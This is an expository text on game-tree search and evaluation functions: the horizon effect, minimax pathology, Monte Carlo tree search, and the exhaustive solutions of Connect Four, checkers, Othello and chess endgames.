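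Strong players are very selective about which moves they examine. In an experiment by de Groot, a chess master thinking aloud examined 16 variations and 44 positions before choosing a move, compared with the billion positions in Shannon's three-move search. It is hard to write rules for leaving out moves as the master did. Shannon warned that $h$ must not reject moves just because they look bad at first, since a move that leaves a piece open to capture may be very strong if the opponent cannot safely take the piece.

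Unlike alpha-beta, this kind of pruning can change the result, because $h$ might reject the best move. Plaat lists the technique as forward pruning and describes it as domain-specific, with variable effectiveness.

Early experience favoured searching every move. Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* recounts that the program Blitz originally used a local evaluation to discard some moves in every position, but the time saved often did not justify the risk. When its programmers got access to a faster Cray computer, they dropped the selection and kept the program's chess knowledge. MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* (2004) likewise says that type A had been much more successful in computer chess, but it uses Shannon's labels a little differently. There, type A means a fast, simple evaluation with a massive search, and type B means a slow, clever evaluation with very little search. Shannon's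 types differed in which lines the program follows and where it stops, and either could use a simple or an elaborate evaluation.

### The horizon effect

A quiescence search does not remove the problem of stopping early. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) coined the term "horizon effect" for errors that arise when the evaluation function interacts with the rule for ending the search. Hans Berliner was a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion. His example of a doomed bishop shows how the error works, and Friedel (2020) goes through it move by move in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*.

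A black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but another black pawn will then advance to c4 and trap it. White cannot save the bishop. Suppose the program searches three plies and then runs a quiescence search that considers only captures.

1. It tries the retreat to b3. Black plays the pawn to c4, White makes any move, and the three plies are over. The quiescence search finds that Black can capture the bishop, so the line scores badly.
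2. It tries advancing a pawn to e5, where it attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and loses little. Black does better to capture the pawn.
3. White now retreats the bishop to b3, and the three plies are over again. Black has no capture that wins the bishop. The advance to c4 would trap it, but that move is not a capture, so the quiescence search does not examine it.
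4. The program compares the loss of a bishop with the loss of a pawn, and gives up the pawn.

After Black takes the pawn, the bishop is still doomed and the program faces the same problem with less material. It then gives up a rook for a black bishop, which again delays the loss beyond the search depth. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, reported programs that continued like this for five or six moves and turned a winning position into a hopeless one. Shannon's $g(P)$ would not have detected the threat to the bishop on b3 either, since nothing attacks it until the pawn advances.

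In 1983, Friedel described an endgame that Black wins easily by letting White take a rook. Many programs of the time tried to save the rook by offering four pawns one after another, and only drew. Human players could exploit this weakness deliberately. Friedel did so against the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer, set to one of its lower levels. He kept threatening a trapped knight instead of capturing it immediately, which led the computer to give up the pawns it needed to win.

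Berliner called these cases the negative horizon effect, because the program delays an unavoidable loss. In the positive horizon effect, it takes a gain too soon or counts one that will not last. One of his positions has a white knight that would score well on a central square, although a black pawn could immediately drive it away. In a five-ply search, White exchanges pawns and then rooks, which uses four plies, and moves the knight to that square on the fifth. The search stops before the pawn can move. No captures are pending, so the quiescence search accepts the position, and the program makes a pawn exchange that it cannot take back.

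In another position, White can make two preparatory bishop moves, which Black cannot prevent, and then promote a pawn to a queen. The promotion lies beyond a three-ply search. If White pushes the pawn at once, Black has to give up a knight for it. That gain is smaller but falls within the search, so the program takes it. Berliner wanted the program to recognise a passed pawn as an asset and compare ways of using it before choosing a move. He did not think that deeper search was the natural remedy.

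Greenblatt had tried to reduce the negative effect by extending the best line by two plies to see whether its advantage survived. Berliner replied that this catches a threat that needs one move but not one that needs two. His own remedy was to choose moves in the quiescence search by the same rules as in the main search, and to make sure that every feature in the evaluation had settled, not just the material. That takes a lot of computation, but *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a program with a learned evaluation, points out that a quiescence search that includes too few moves still suffers from milder forms of the horizon effect. Such searches usually have no depth limit, so they also rely on running out of moves to consider in order to stop.

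Berliner built a selective program, CAPS-II, to test his approach. It examined between 1.5 and 3 moves per position on average and regularly searched up to ten plies, while the best programs reached five. Even at 3 moves per position, a ten-ply search has about 59,000 leaves, fewer than the 100,000 in a five-ply search of ten moves per position. CAPS-II solved tactical problems that its rivals could not, but Berliner acknowledged that it did not play very good chess. It lacked positional knowledge and missed some short combinations that an exhaustive search would have found.

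Berliner had also argued that no one could extend the most successful programs of the day to master strength. That prediction failed, and in 1997 Deep Blue, an alpha-beta program with a hand-written evaluation, beat the world champion. His diagnosis of the horizon effect has held up better. Marsland, in a passage that the Chessprogramming Wiki quotes, still called the effect an unresolved defect in 1992. But faster search has made the old examples hard to reproduce. When Friedel republished his article in 2020, he wanted readers to experience the 1983 mistake with the rook, but a modern engine running in a web browser avoided it with a thousandth of a second per move.

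### Different rules for different phases

Berliner also described a pawn endgame that greater depth alone would not have solved at the time. The evaluation rewards a central king, so a five-ply search moves White's king to the centre. Every king move from there lowers the score, so the program chooses the one that lowers it least. A human player would notice that White can win easily by walking the king round the edge of the board to attack Black's undefended pawns. That route is longer than the search, and the feature that ought to guide the king along it favours keeping the king in the centre.

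Centrality is also the wrong goal for a king earlier in the game, when exposure puts it in danger. Shannon divided chess into an opening of about ten moves, a middle game, and an endgame with only kings, pawns and one or two pieces a side. He recommended a different program for each and confined his formula to the middle game. Someone then has to decide where each phase ends. If the program switches formulas at a fixed amount of material, a single exchange that crosses the boundary can change the score even when the position has hardly changed. A program with an exposed king might then exchange rooks mainly because the endgame formula doesn't penalise the exposure.

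### An inventory of the choices

The table gathers the points of judgement in a program that stops early.

| Point of judgement | What someone has to decide | Shannon's proposal for chess |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which properties of a position count | Material, pawn weaknesses and mobility, with others in an appendix |
| Weights | How much each property counts against the others | Traditional piece values, plus rough estimates of 0.5 and 0.1 |
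| Stopping rule | Which positions are settled enough to score | $g(P)=0$, after at least two moves and at most about ten |
| Move selection | Which legal moves to leave unexplored | $h(P,M)$, with a threshold that rises with depth |
| Game phase | When one set of rules replaces another | Separate programs for the opening, middle game and endgame |

Both the search and the evaluation function contain judgement, because the search includes the stopping rule and the selection of moves. Some choices can be avoided. A type A program examines every legal move, so it needs no selection rule, and a program can use one formula for the whole game. If the formula has a single feature, such as the number of open lines, there may be no weights to choose. But a search that stops before the end of the game still needs a stopping rule and at least one feature to score the positions where it stops.

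## What can be proved about searching deeper with an imperfect evaluation

A designer who doubts an evaluation function can let the program search deeper before applying it. In chess this usually helps, as matches between copies of one program searching to different depths have shown. But no general theorem guarantees an improvement, and for some games one can prove that searching deeper makes play worse.

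### Two cases without error

Searching deeper can't do harm if the evaluation is exact, as Nim's binary rule is. Suppose there is a pile of two matches and a pile of one, and the player who takes the last match wins. In binary the piles are 10 and 01. Each column contains a single one, so the player to move can win, and a one-ply search finds the winning move.

| Move | Piles left | Ones in each column | Opponent's position |
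|---|---|---|---|
| Take one match from the larger pile | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | Lost |
| Take the whole larger pile | 1 | 0 and 1 | Won |
| Take the smaller pile | 2 | 1 and 0 | Won |

The full tree has only five complete games, and searching it gives the same answer. After the first move the opponent has to take one match, and the player takes the other. In the 1988 article *Minimaxing*, Kaindl calls games like Nim very rare. For nearly all others, nobody knows how to work out the exact value from the position alone.

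The other safe case is exhaustive search, which never calls the evaluation function. Between these two cases, the result depends on both the search and the evaluation, and their errors can combine in unexpected ways.

### Minimax uses only the order of the scores

Only the order of an evaluation function's scores affects play, as with the three scores in tic-tac-toe. Suppose a designer replaces every leaf score $x$ with $g(x)$, where $g$ is any strictly increasing function, such as doubling or cubing. Then $\max(g(x),g(y))=g(\max(x,y))$, and the same holds for the minimum. Every backed-up score therefore becomes $g$ of its old value, and the best move at the root remains the best.

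This applies to the finished score, not to the weights inside it. Changing Shannon's mobility weight from 0.1 to 0.05 changed the move because it changed the order of two leaves. Once the order is settled, the designer doesn't have to specify how much better one position is than another.

That freedom disappears when a program averages scores. In the example below, each of two moves leads to two possible leaves. The opponent picks the leaf in a game like chess, while a dice roll may determine it in a game like backgammon.

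| Move | Leaf scores | Minimum | Average | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 2.12 |
| B | 1 and 9 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Minimax prefers A, and it still does after the program takes the square root of every score. If a fair coin picks the leaf, the program should compare averages, and then B is better on the original scale and A is better on the square-root scale. Both scales put the four leaves in the same order, but they give different answers to whether the chance of a 9 is worth the risk of a 1. The designer therefore has to judge how far apart the scores should be, which minimax doesn't require. Only multiplying every score by a positive number or adding a constant is certain to preserve a choice based on averages.

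Monte Carlo tree search also works with averages, even in games without dice. It is the method behind AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Plaat, in the textbook *Learning to Play*, contrasts its averaging with the minimax rule of alpha-beta programs. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the usual version, called UCT. On each pass the program walks down the tree until it meets a new position, evaluates it, and adds the result to the running average of every position along the path. On the way down it picks the move with the highest value of

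$$
\bar{Q}+c\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n_{\text{move}}}}
$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the move's average score so far, $n$ counts the visits to the current position and $n_{\text{move}}$ the visits to the position after the move. The second term favours moves that the program has seldom tried, and the designer sets its strength with $c$. Even doubling all the scores changes this search unless the designer doubles $c$ as well.

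### How an error travels up the tree

In the simplest model, an imperfect evaluation labels each leaf "won" or "lost" for the player to move. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, and every position has two moves. A one-ply search labels a position "won" if at least one of its moves seems to win.

| True state of the position | What has to happen for the search to misread it | Probability | With $e=0.1$ |
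|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | At least one losing move seems to win | $1-(1-e)^2$ | 0.19 |
| Won by one move only | The winning move seems to lose, and the evaluation is right about the other | $e(1-e)$ | 0.09 |
| Won by either move | Both winning moves seem to lose | $e^2$ | 0.01 |

The search misjudges lost positions most often because it calls a position won if the evaluation mistakes even one losing move for a winning one. In the middle row, if the evaluation is wrong about both moves, the search correctly calls the position won but plays the losing move.

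Whether errors grow overall depends on how common each kind of position is. Let $k$ be the share of positions that are lost for the player to move. If true values are assigned at random and this share is the same at every level, then $k=(1-k)^2$, because a position is lost only when both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. This gives $k\approx0.382$. Another 47.2 per cent of positions have one winning move, and 14.6 per cent have two. The average error rate after one ply is therefore 11.7 per cent, up from 10 per cent. Repeating the calculation, with separate error rates for lost and won positions, gives 14.1 per cent after two plies, 16.0 after three and 19.3 after four.

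Donald Beal found in 1980 that searching deeper can increase the error rate of an imperfect evaluation, and he reprinted the analysis in his thesis, *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999). The analysis assumes that every position has $b$ moves and is either a win or a loss, that the share of each stays the same from level to level, and that errors are rare and independent of the true values. Each ply of search then multiplies the error rate by $bk/(1-k)$, where $k=(1-k)^b$. The factor is 1.24 for two moves, 1.97 for ten and 2.82 for forty. With forty moves, three plies multiply a small error rate by about 22. "This result is disappointing," Beal wrote, since everyone knew that search worked in practice.

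Beal offered six possible reasons for the mismatch. One was that the error rate might be the wrong thing to measure, because a program has to choose a move rather than grade a position.

### Games in which deeper search plays worse

Dana Nau measured the choice of move instead, and the problem remained. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) describes an infinite class of game trees in which searching deeper makes decisions more and more random, as long as the search stops before the end of the game. According to Kaindl, the proof assumes that all positions have the same number of moves, that wherever the choice matters, a fixed number of moves lead to one result and the rest to the other, and that the evaluation's errors are independent and follow the same distribution at every leaf.

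*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) addresses the objection that no real evaluation behaves like this by analysing a playable game with a sensible evaluation. Judea Pearl had devised the game for a different purpose, to study the efficiency of search procedures. Each square of a board receives a 1 with probability 0.382 and otherwise a 0. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until a single square is left. If it contains a 1, whoever moved last wins. The evaluation counts the remaining 1s, which is reasonable because more of them make a win for the last mover more likely.

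The table gives the chance of choosing correctly with 14 moves left to play, when one move wins and the other loses. The "incremental" game in the last column is Nau's variant.

| Plies searched | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 3 | 58.6% | 91.8% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 7 | 56.7% | 95.4% |
| 9 | 55.6% | 96.6% |
| 11 | 55.2% | 97.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
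| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a program that searches twelve of the fourteen plies plays about as well as one that picks moves at random, while a program that searches thirteen plays perfectly. At twelve plies each leaf still has four squares, and its score is the number of 1s among them, from 0 to 4. Alternating maxima and minima over many independent leaves drives almost every backed-up score to 2, so the program has to choose between tied moves. At thirteen plies only two squares remain, and the player who moves last wins if either is a 1, so counting the 1s gives the exact result.

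The evaluation also gets much better as the game goes on. A one-ply search chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time with fourteen moves left and 90 per cent with four left. A deeper search therefore uses more accurate scores, but it still chooses worse. Nau found that extra depth tended to help only within about seven moves of the end.

### Why chess mostly escapes

The incremental game has the same rules and evaluation as Pearl's game, but its board is filled differently. Each branch of the tree receives +1 or −1 at random, and a final square gets a 1 if the numbers on the path to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their history therefore tend to have similar values. Nau simulated 3,200 games of each length and found no pathology at any length. Chess presumably resembles this game more than it resembles Pearl's, because one move changes only a small part of the board.

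Beal reached a similar conclusion in 1982 by adding clusters to the earlier model. In a given fraction of positions, all the moves lead to the same result, and in the others the results are scattered as before. With 16 moves per position, lookahead starts to reduce errors when the fraction passes about 0.3. Beal then checked the endgame of king and pawn against king, whose results were completely known. With the pawn on a rook's file, 17,773 positions had moves that all led to the same result, compared with about 5,000 expected from a random scatter. Beal estimated the clustered fraction in this endgame at 0.7 to 0.8, high enough for lookahead to reduce errors in the model.

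Suppose each position offers two moves that always have the same value, and start again from an error rate of 10 per cent. After one ply, the search misreads 19 per cent of lost positions but only 1 per cent of won ones. On the next ply the two kinds exchange roles, and the rates fall to 2 per cent for lost positions and 3.6 per cent for won ones. This model explains why scores become more reliable, but it makes no difference which move the program plays. A real game also needs positions where the choice matters.

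Researchers disagree about how similar neighbouring chess positions are. Pearl doubted that the similarity was strong enough, because a player who tries to can spoil almost any good position in one move. Kaindl replies that Pearl was thinking of the positions that arise when people play, while a program that searches every move spends most of its time on positions reached by stupid moves. At most of its leaves, one side is already so far ahead that another stupid move won't change the result.

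Later measurements give Pearl some support. Nguyen and Ramanujan used 20-ply searches by the chess engine Stockfish in place of true values, with about 20,000 positions in each sample. In 40 to 50 per cent of the positions, more than nine tenths of the alternatives to the best move changed the winner. However, the measure has no draws and counts every position as a win for the side Stockfish rates higher, so a move that takes a player from slightly better to slightly worse counts as changing the winner. Positions from 36 plies into the game split into two groups, one where nearly every alternative changed the winner and one where hardly any did, so chess seems to contain regions of both kinds.

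Pearl's own explanation was that real games can end early. A checkmate in the middle of the tree has an exact score, which makes the scores of the positions just above it more reliable. Bruce Abramson tested the idea by running one program with two evaluation functions. Abramson's *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* reports pathology with the function that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, and none with the function that recognised them at various levels. In a second paper, *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* (1985), Abramson proved that an evaluation that doesn't check for certain patterns of forced wins becomes less likely to force a win as the search deepens.

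Early endings can make deeper search more reliable, but they are probably not why it works in chess. Kaindl cites statistics from the program Merlin at the fourth World Computer Chess Championship, where positions in which the game was over usually made up less than 0.1 per cent of the search tree. Search is useful even when it doesn't reach any of them. It very often finds forced gains or losses of material, which a count of the pieces can score fairly reliably once the captures are over.

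Another popular explanation was that evaluation gets more accurate towards the end of the game. Pearl's game shows that this is not always enough. In Beal's first model, with two moves per position, the error rate would have to fall by about 19 per cent with every ply for deeper search to break even. With forty moves, it would have to fall by about 65 per cent. Nothing suggests that chess evaluations improve at that rate. The experts whom Nau consulted didn't believe that the evaluations improved at all, and Nau calls the evaluations notoriously inaccurate in the endgame.

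Kaindl thinks the important difference is between quiet and unsettled positions. Scores are much more reliable in quiet positions, so a quiescence search lowers the error rate at the leaves. Kaindl built a model on this idea but could not solve it mathematically, and presents it as a conjecture. If it is right, much of the benefit of searching deeper depends on the rule for where to stop.

Scores in chess are also graded, while most of these models allow only wins and losses. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (Luštrek, 2008) summarises work on a model that used real numbers for both true values and scores. Deeper search helped in that model, even though neighbouring positions had unrelated values.

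A small calculation suggests why. If each position has two moves and the leaves have independent true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of those values is 0.29. Taking the maximum of each pair reduces it to 0.24, and after four plies of alternating maxima and minima it is 0.16. True values therefore lie further apart at the leaves than near the root, so an evaluation whose errors are the same size everywhere is less likely to put two positions in the wrong order at the leaves. A win-or-loss model with one error rate for all depths omits this effect.

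### A wrong score can still give the right move

Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge*, tested these explanations on a real endgame, king and rook against king. A database gave the exact number of moves to mate for each of 28,056 positions. They added random noise to every entry, searched up to 32 plies with the noisy values, and compared the results with the original entries.

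The backed-up values were at best slightly closer to the truth than the noisy ones, and sometimes further from it. This happened even though the endgame has related positions and plenty of chances to blunder. When the noise was moderate, White's play still improved with depth until it levelled off. With a standard deviation of five moves or more, White could not give mate within the fifty moves allowed.

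Sadikov and colleagues attribute the contradiction to a bias. Suppose two leaves are both really worth 10 and the evaluation gives each of them 9 or 11 with equal probability. The lower of the two scores is 9 three times out of four, so the minimum averages 9.5. Minimax selects favourable errors at the bottom of the tree and passes them up. This happens after every move, so the effect is much like adding a constant to all the scores, which does no harm because minimax uses only their order. When the researchers subtracted the bias, the remaining error fell sharply with depth. Beal's suspicion about measuring the wrong thing was therefore justified, at least for this endgame.

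The bias is only roughly constant, because it depends on how many moves are available. Suppose an evaluation returns random numbers between 0 and 1. If the opponent has four replies, the lowest of their scores averages 1/5, and with nine replies it averages 1/10. A two-ply search therefore tends to choose moves that leave the opponent few replies. Beal mentions a 1994 experiment in which minimax improved even random evaluations, and this tendency is a likely reason. Shannon had to write a preference for mobility into the formula by hand, whereas here it comes from the search and the rules of the game, though whether it is a good preference still depends on the game.

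In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) combined several of the competing explanations. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, they found that pathology was worst when there were many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions and few distinct scores. It wasn't widespread in real games, but it occurred in certain parts of chess and in some variants of kalah, a game of sowing stones.

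### Averaging can blur exact scores

With an exact evaluation, minimax needs to search only one ply, and searching deeper does no harm. Monte Carlo tree search lacks this guarantee. The table covers a hypothetical game with two moves per position, in which every won position has exactly one winning move. It gives the share of later positions that are wins for the player at the root, who starts from a won position.

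| Plies from the root | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

Minimax would tell the two moves apart at any of these depths. If a program averaged over all positions equally, the difference between the moves would shrink to a quarter of its size every two plies, even though the program scored each position correctly. This is because the averages include many lines that start with a blunder by one side or the other.

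UCT counteracts this by spending more of its visits on moves that have scored well. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that it can still become pathological, even with a perfect evaluation, if $c$ is at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\log N)}$ for a search of $N$ positions. For 10,000 positions, $c$ would have to be at least about 233,000, which is so large that the scores have almost no influence on where the program looks. They also found pathology in experiments on a range of games of this type, using noisy scores modelled on Stockfish's evaluations. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that UCT settles on the best move given unlimited time, but Coquelin and Munos showed a year later that in the worst case the time needed can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

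## Games and endgames solved by complete calculation

Researchers have completed exhaustive searches for Connect Four, checkers and Othello, and for every chess ending with up to seven pieces, so errors in an evaluation function cannot affect those results. For checkers and Othello, they used an evaluation function only to decide which positions to search first.

### Three kinds of solution

A game is ultra-weakly solved when the result of perfect play from the start is known, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. The usual example is Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Because draws are impossible and the second player can't force a win, for the same reason as in tic-tac-toe, the first player must be able to force one. This argument doesn't show which moves are good, and on large boards nobody knows how to force the win (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson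 and colleagues, *Checkers Is Solved*, 2007).

A weak solution gives a game's result under perfect play and a strategy that secures it from the starting position against any replies. Go-Moku, or five in a row, has a weak solution in which the first player wins, and a program can demonstrate the win. A strong solution gives the result of every position that can arise. Backward induction provides one for tic-tac-toe, and *Pentago is a First Player Win* (2014) reports one for Pentago, a much larger game.

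These definitions usually assume reasonable computing resources. Without that condition the minimax rule would already count as a solution of chess.

| Game | Possible positions | Solution | Result | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² | Strong | First player wins | 47 hours on one processor core |
| Checkers | 5.0 × 10²⁰ | Weak | Draw | Tables of 3.9 × 10¹³ positions, plus a search of about 10¹⁴ |
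| Othello | About 10²⁸ | Weak | Draw | A search of about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions |

### Connect Four

Players of Connect Four drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) reports that Allen and Allis solved the game independently in 1988 and published 15 days apart. Allis relied on strategic knowledge, such as how to leave the opponent only harmful moves. Like Nim's binary rule, a strategic rule involves no judgement once someone has proved it. Tromp later stored the result of every position after eight plies, and a search can solve deeper positions in seconds.

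Böck's own program produced a table of all the positions. It first worked forwards from the empty board to find the positions that can arise after each ply. Then it started from the full boards and applied the same backward induction as for tic-tac-toe.

The program handles whole sets of positions at once and stores each set as a decision diagram, a network of yes-or-no questions about the board. The finished table takes 89.6 GB, or about a sixth of a bit per position. The program ran out of memory with the standard way of describing the board, but Böck's more compact description made the calculation possible without changing any position's value.

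The first player wins by starting in the centre, and against the best defence the win comes on ply 41 of a possible 42.

### Checkers: from likely results to proven ones

Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta began work on checkers in 1989. They worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, about one in 13 million of all possible positions. A managing program also built the proof forwards from the starting position, sending individual positions to other computers to solve. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so most lines of play soon come down to ten pieces.

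The forward search used the evaluation function of Chinook, the team's championship program, in a way the team had described two years earlier in *Solving Checkers* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues). A checker counted for 100 points, and for the first opening the team solved, the program started with a threshold of 125. It treated any position scoring above +125 as a win and any below −125 as a loss, and completed a provisional proof on that assumption. It then raised the threshold five points at a time, each time going back to the positions that no longer qualified. Once the threshold exceeded any possible score, no assumed results were left.

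The opening was the White Doctor, which gives Black such a bad position that experts recommend sacrificing a checker. The provisional proof took a month. Raising the threshold and checking for bugs took another eight, and in August 2004 the team thought they had finished. An inspection then showed that the program had skipped some trivial positions in which one side was at least seven checkers ahead. No player would doubt the results of these positions, but a proof can't leave them out, and the team needed until January 2005 to resolve them all.

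Most of the effort went into proving results that were already likely. A player in a hopeless position can give away checkers just to delay reaching a position whose result is known, and the program has to follow every such line to its end.

Human opinion also guided the search. The team gave the program a line of play that experts considered best for both sides. The program didn't need this line, but without it wasted a lot of effort looking for the important ones. Later the team had to show that one of Black's first moves, 12-16, doesn't win. Proving that the reply 23-19 draws would have settled this with a single opening. But experts thought 23-19 loses, and a preliminary analysis supported them, so the team proved a different reply, which took seven openings.

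The complete proof covers 19 openings. The managing program sent out about 15.1 million positions for them, but the smallest proof the team could extract contains 3.3 million. Better guidance would have avoided some of the extra work without changing the result, a draw.

### Othello: what a wrong prediction cost

In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) separated prediction from proof even more clearly. Othello starts with four stones on a 64-square board. Players turn over lines of enemy stones by trapping them between two of their own, and whoever has more stones at the end wins.

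Takizawa first listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, leaving out those without a legal move and counting symmetrical ones once. Edax, a strong Othello program, evaluated each position for ten seconds, or longer if it looked close to a draw. From these scores Takizawa chose 2,587 positions and predicted the result of each. If all the predictions were correct, Othello had to be a draw.

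So few positions were enough because a proof doesn't need every move. A proof that Black can at least draw needs only one adequate move for Black at each turn, but it must answer every move by White. The roles are reversed in a proof that White can at least draw. The evaluation suggested which adequate moves to try. When two scored the same, Takizawa preferred positions that occurred often in a database of 61,549 human games.

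The next stage was to prove the 2,587 predictions, by solving positions with 36 empty squares:

1. The program estimates the values of the positions with 36 empty squares and lists those that would prove the prediction if the estimates were right.
2. Edax searches the listed positions to the end of the game.
3. The program records the exact results and makes a new list. If a result differs from its estimate, the proof may now need other positions.
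4. When the new list is empty, the exact results prove the value.

Suppose Black has moves A and B, and A has the higher estimated score. The program lists the positions it needs after A, but the exact results show that A loses, so it has to prove B instead. The program has lost the time it spent on A, but A's high score doesn't affect the value it finally proves. In a depth-limited search, the same wrong score could have made the program choose A.

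All 2,587 predictions were correct. Proving them took exact results for 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax searched about a billion positions to get each one. At the speed Takizawa gives, one 3 GHz core would have needed about 1,300 years to do this.

Much of that time went to lopsided positions, as it had in checkers. Edax took unusually long on some of them, and Takizawa suspects systematic errors in its evaluation of positions that rarely occur in real games. Takizawa was also unsure at first that the game was a draw, so the early searches covered a slightly wider range of scores than a draw required, to remain usable if the value turned out to be a two-stone loss.

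*Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database* (2024) describes a solver for a variant of Go. A neural network directs the solver's search, and another part of the system keeps retraining the network during the proof.

Takizawa speculates that chess might be the next major game to be weakly solved. In the best case, alpha-beta examines roughly the square root of the full tree, and the searches for checkers and Othello both examined roughly 10⁴ times the square root of the number of positions in the game. At the same ratio, chess would require examining about 10²⁶ positions, a hundred million times as many as Othello. Two games are weak evidence that the ratio holds generally, and chess lacks both the compulsory captures of checkers and the steadily filling board of Othello.

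### Trusting the calculation

These results depend on the programs and computers being free of errors, not on the accuracy of an evaluation function. Takizawa ran most of the calculation on machines with error-correcting memory and published the software. For checkers, the independent programmer Ed Gilbert had confirmed all the nine-piece tables and 30 per cent of the ten-piece ones by 2005. For Go, however, nobody can reproduce the published values of empty small boards from public material, according to *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026).

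Schaeffer and colleagues, citing Beal's thesis, argue that a single wrong result 40 plies from the start would almost certainly leave the value of checkers unchanged. Beal also showed that search can amplify errors, but that result concerned errors scattered over all the leaves. In the simple model with two moves per position, a single error passes up one ply only if the other move doesn't win, which has a probability of 0.618, so its chance of surviving 40 plies is about four in a billion. A wrong result would still leave a gap in the proof, even if the conclusion was right.

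### Between weak and strong

A weak solution guarantees only the result of perfect play from the starting position. If the game is a draw and the opponent blunders, a player following the solution may miss the win. Takizawa's Othello program and the checkers proof both have this limitation. A strong solution covers every blunder, but it also covers huge numbers of positions that a perfect player would never allow.

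Takizawa (2026), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, proposes an intermediate standard. One player always makes a best move, using a fixed rule to choose between equally good ones, while the opponent can play anything. A game is semi-strongly solved when, whichever player moves first, we know the exact value of every position that can arise this way and the best move whenever it is the perfect player's turn. The perfect player can then exploit every mistake the opponent makes.

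| Positions | Othello on a 6 × 6 board | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Weak solution | 1,339,211,721 | 96,450,672 |
| Semi-strong solution, with its proof | 42,987,234,221 | 499,443,974 |
| Part of the semi-strong solution kept for play | 97,252,321 | 342,134,570 |
| Strong solution | More than 4.4 trillion | 4,531,985,219,092 |

The strong-solution count for small Othello is incomplete because Takizawa ran out of storage at 25 discs. For Connect Four, the program used Böck's table to try the best moves first, so the figures measure the size of a well-ordered proof rather than the work needed to find one.

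The rule for choosing between equally good moves affects which positions the solution covers. In Connect Four, Takizawa preferred the move nearest the centre, then the one further left. The scoring also affects which moves are best. In Othello, a move that wins by two stones is as good as one that wins by twenty if only wins, draws and losses count, but not if the margin counts too. A designer has to choose both the tie-breaking rule and the scoring before the calculation starts.

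### Retrograde analysis

Connect Four adds a disc on every ply, so a program can work backwards one ply at a time. In chess the same position can come up again, and the program needs a different way to organise the work. Retrograde analysis starts from finished games and takes moves back. For one combination of pieces, it goes like this:

1. List every legal position, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
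2. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move. For captures and promotions, look up the result in tables already completed.
3. Take back one move from each lost position. The player who could have made that move has a win, so mark the earlier position as won.
4. Take back one move from each newly won position. The earlier position may be lost, but mark it only if all its legal moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
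5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they add nothing. The positions still unmarked are draws, because neither player can force a win.

If White has a king on b6 and a rook on h8, a Black king on b8 is checkmated. With the rook back on h1 and White to move, White wins. Black's king could have reached b8 from a8 or c8. From a8 it has no other legal move, so that position is lost for Black. From c8 it could also have gone to d7 or d8. The program hasn't yet marked the resulting positions as wins for White, so it leaves the c8 position unmarked until a later pass marks it as lost.

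The order of the tables matters because a capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces and a promotion to one with fewer pawns. Players usually promote to a queen but may choose a rook, bishop or knight. The table for rook and three pawns against rook and pawn depends on 175 other eight-piece endings, counting the kings as pieces. Allowing only queens would reduce this to eight, according to Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess site. Chess players are right that the other promotions rarely matter, but a table that relied on that judgement would give wrong results for the few positions that need them.

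### Chess with seven and eight pieces

The tables for chess, called tablebases, are complete up to seven pieces. The free set, which revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 TB, or about 0.35 bits per position. Bojun Guo produced it in five months with a program by Ronald de Man, on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. Engines can look up these results during a game, though this adds little to their playing strength.

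There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ positions with eight pieces, around 90 times as many as with seven. Kryukov (2026) calculated in *Tablebase suggestion* that the largest single eight-piece ending has 87,076,702,767,652 positions, a fifth of the seven-piece total.

Lichess has published part of the eight-piece set, computed by Marc Bourzutschky. This part contains positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote without a capture. Any capture leaves seven pieces, and the results for seven pieces are already known. If another pawn promotes without capturing, the facing pair remains, so the new position is still in this part of the set. Bourzutschky could therefore compute these positions without the rest of the eight-piece tables.

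The set has about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ positions and takes up 63 TiB. It contains 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions but covers roughly half of the eight-piece endings that occur in play, because a game starts with eight pairs of facing pawns and at least one pair often survives. Bourzutschky left out endings in which one side has only a king and a pawn, judging them probably not very interesting.

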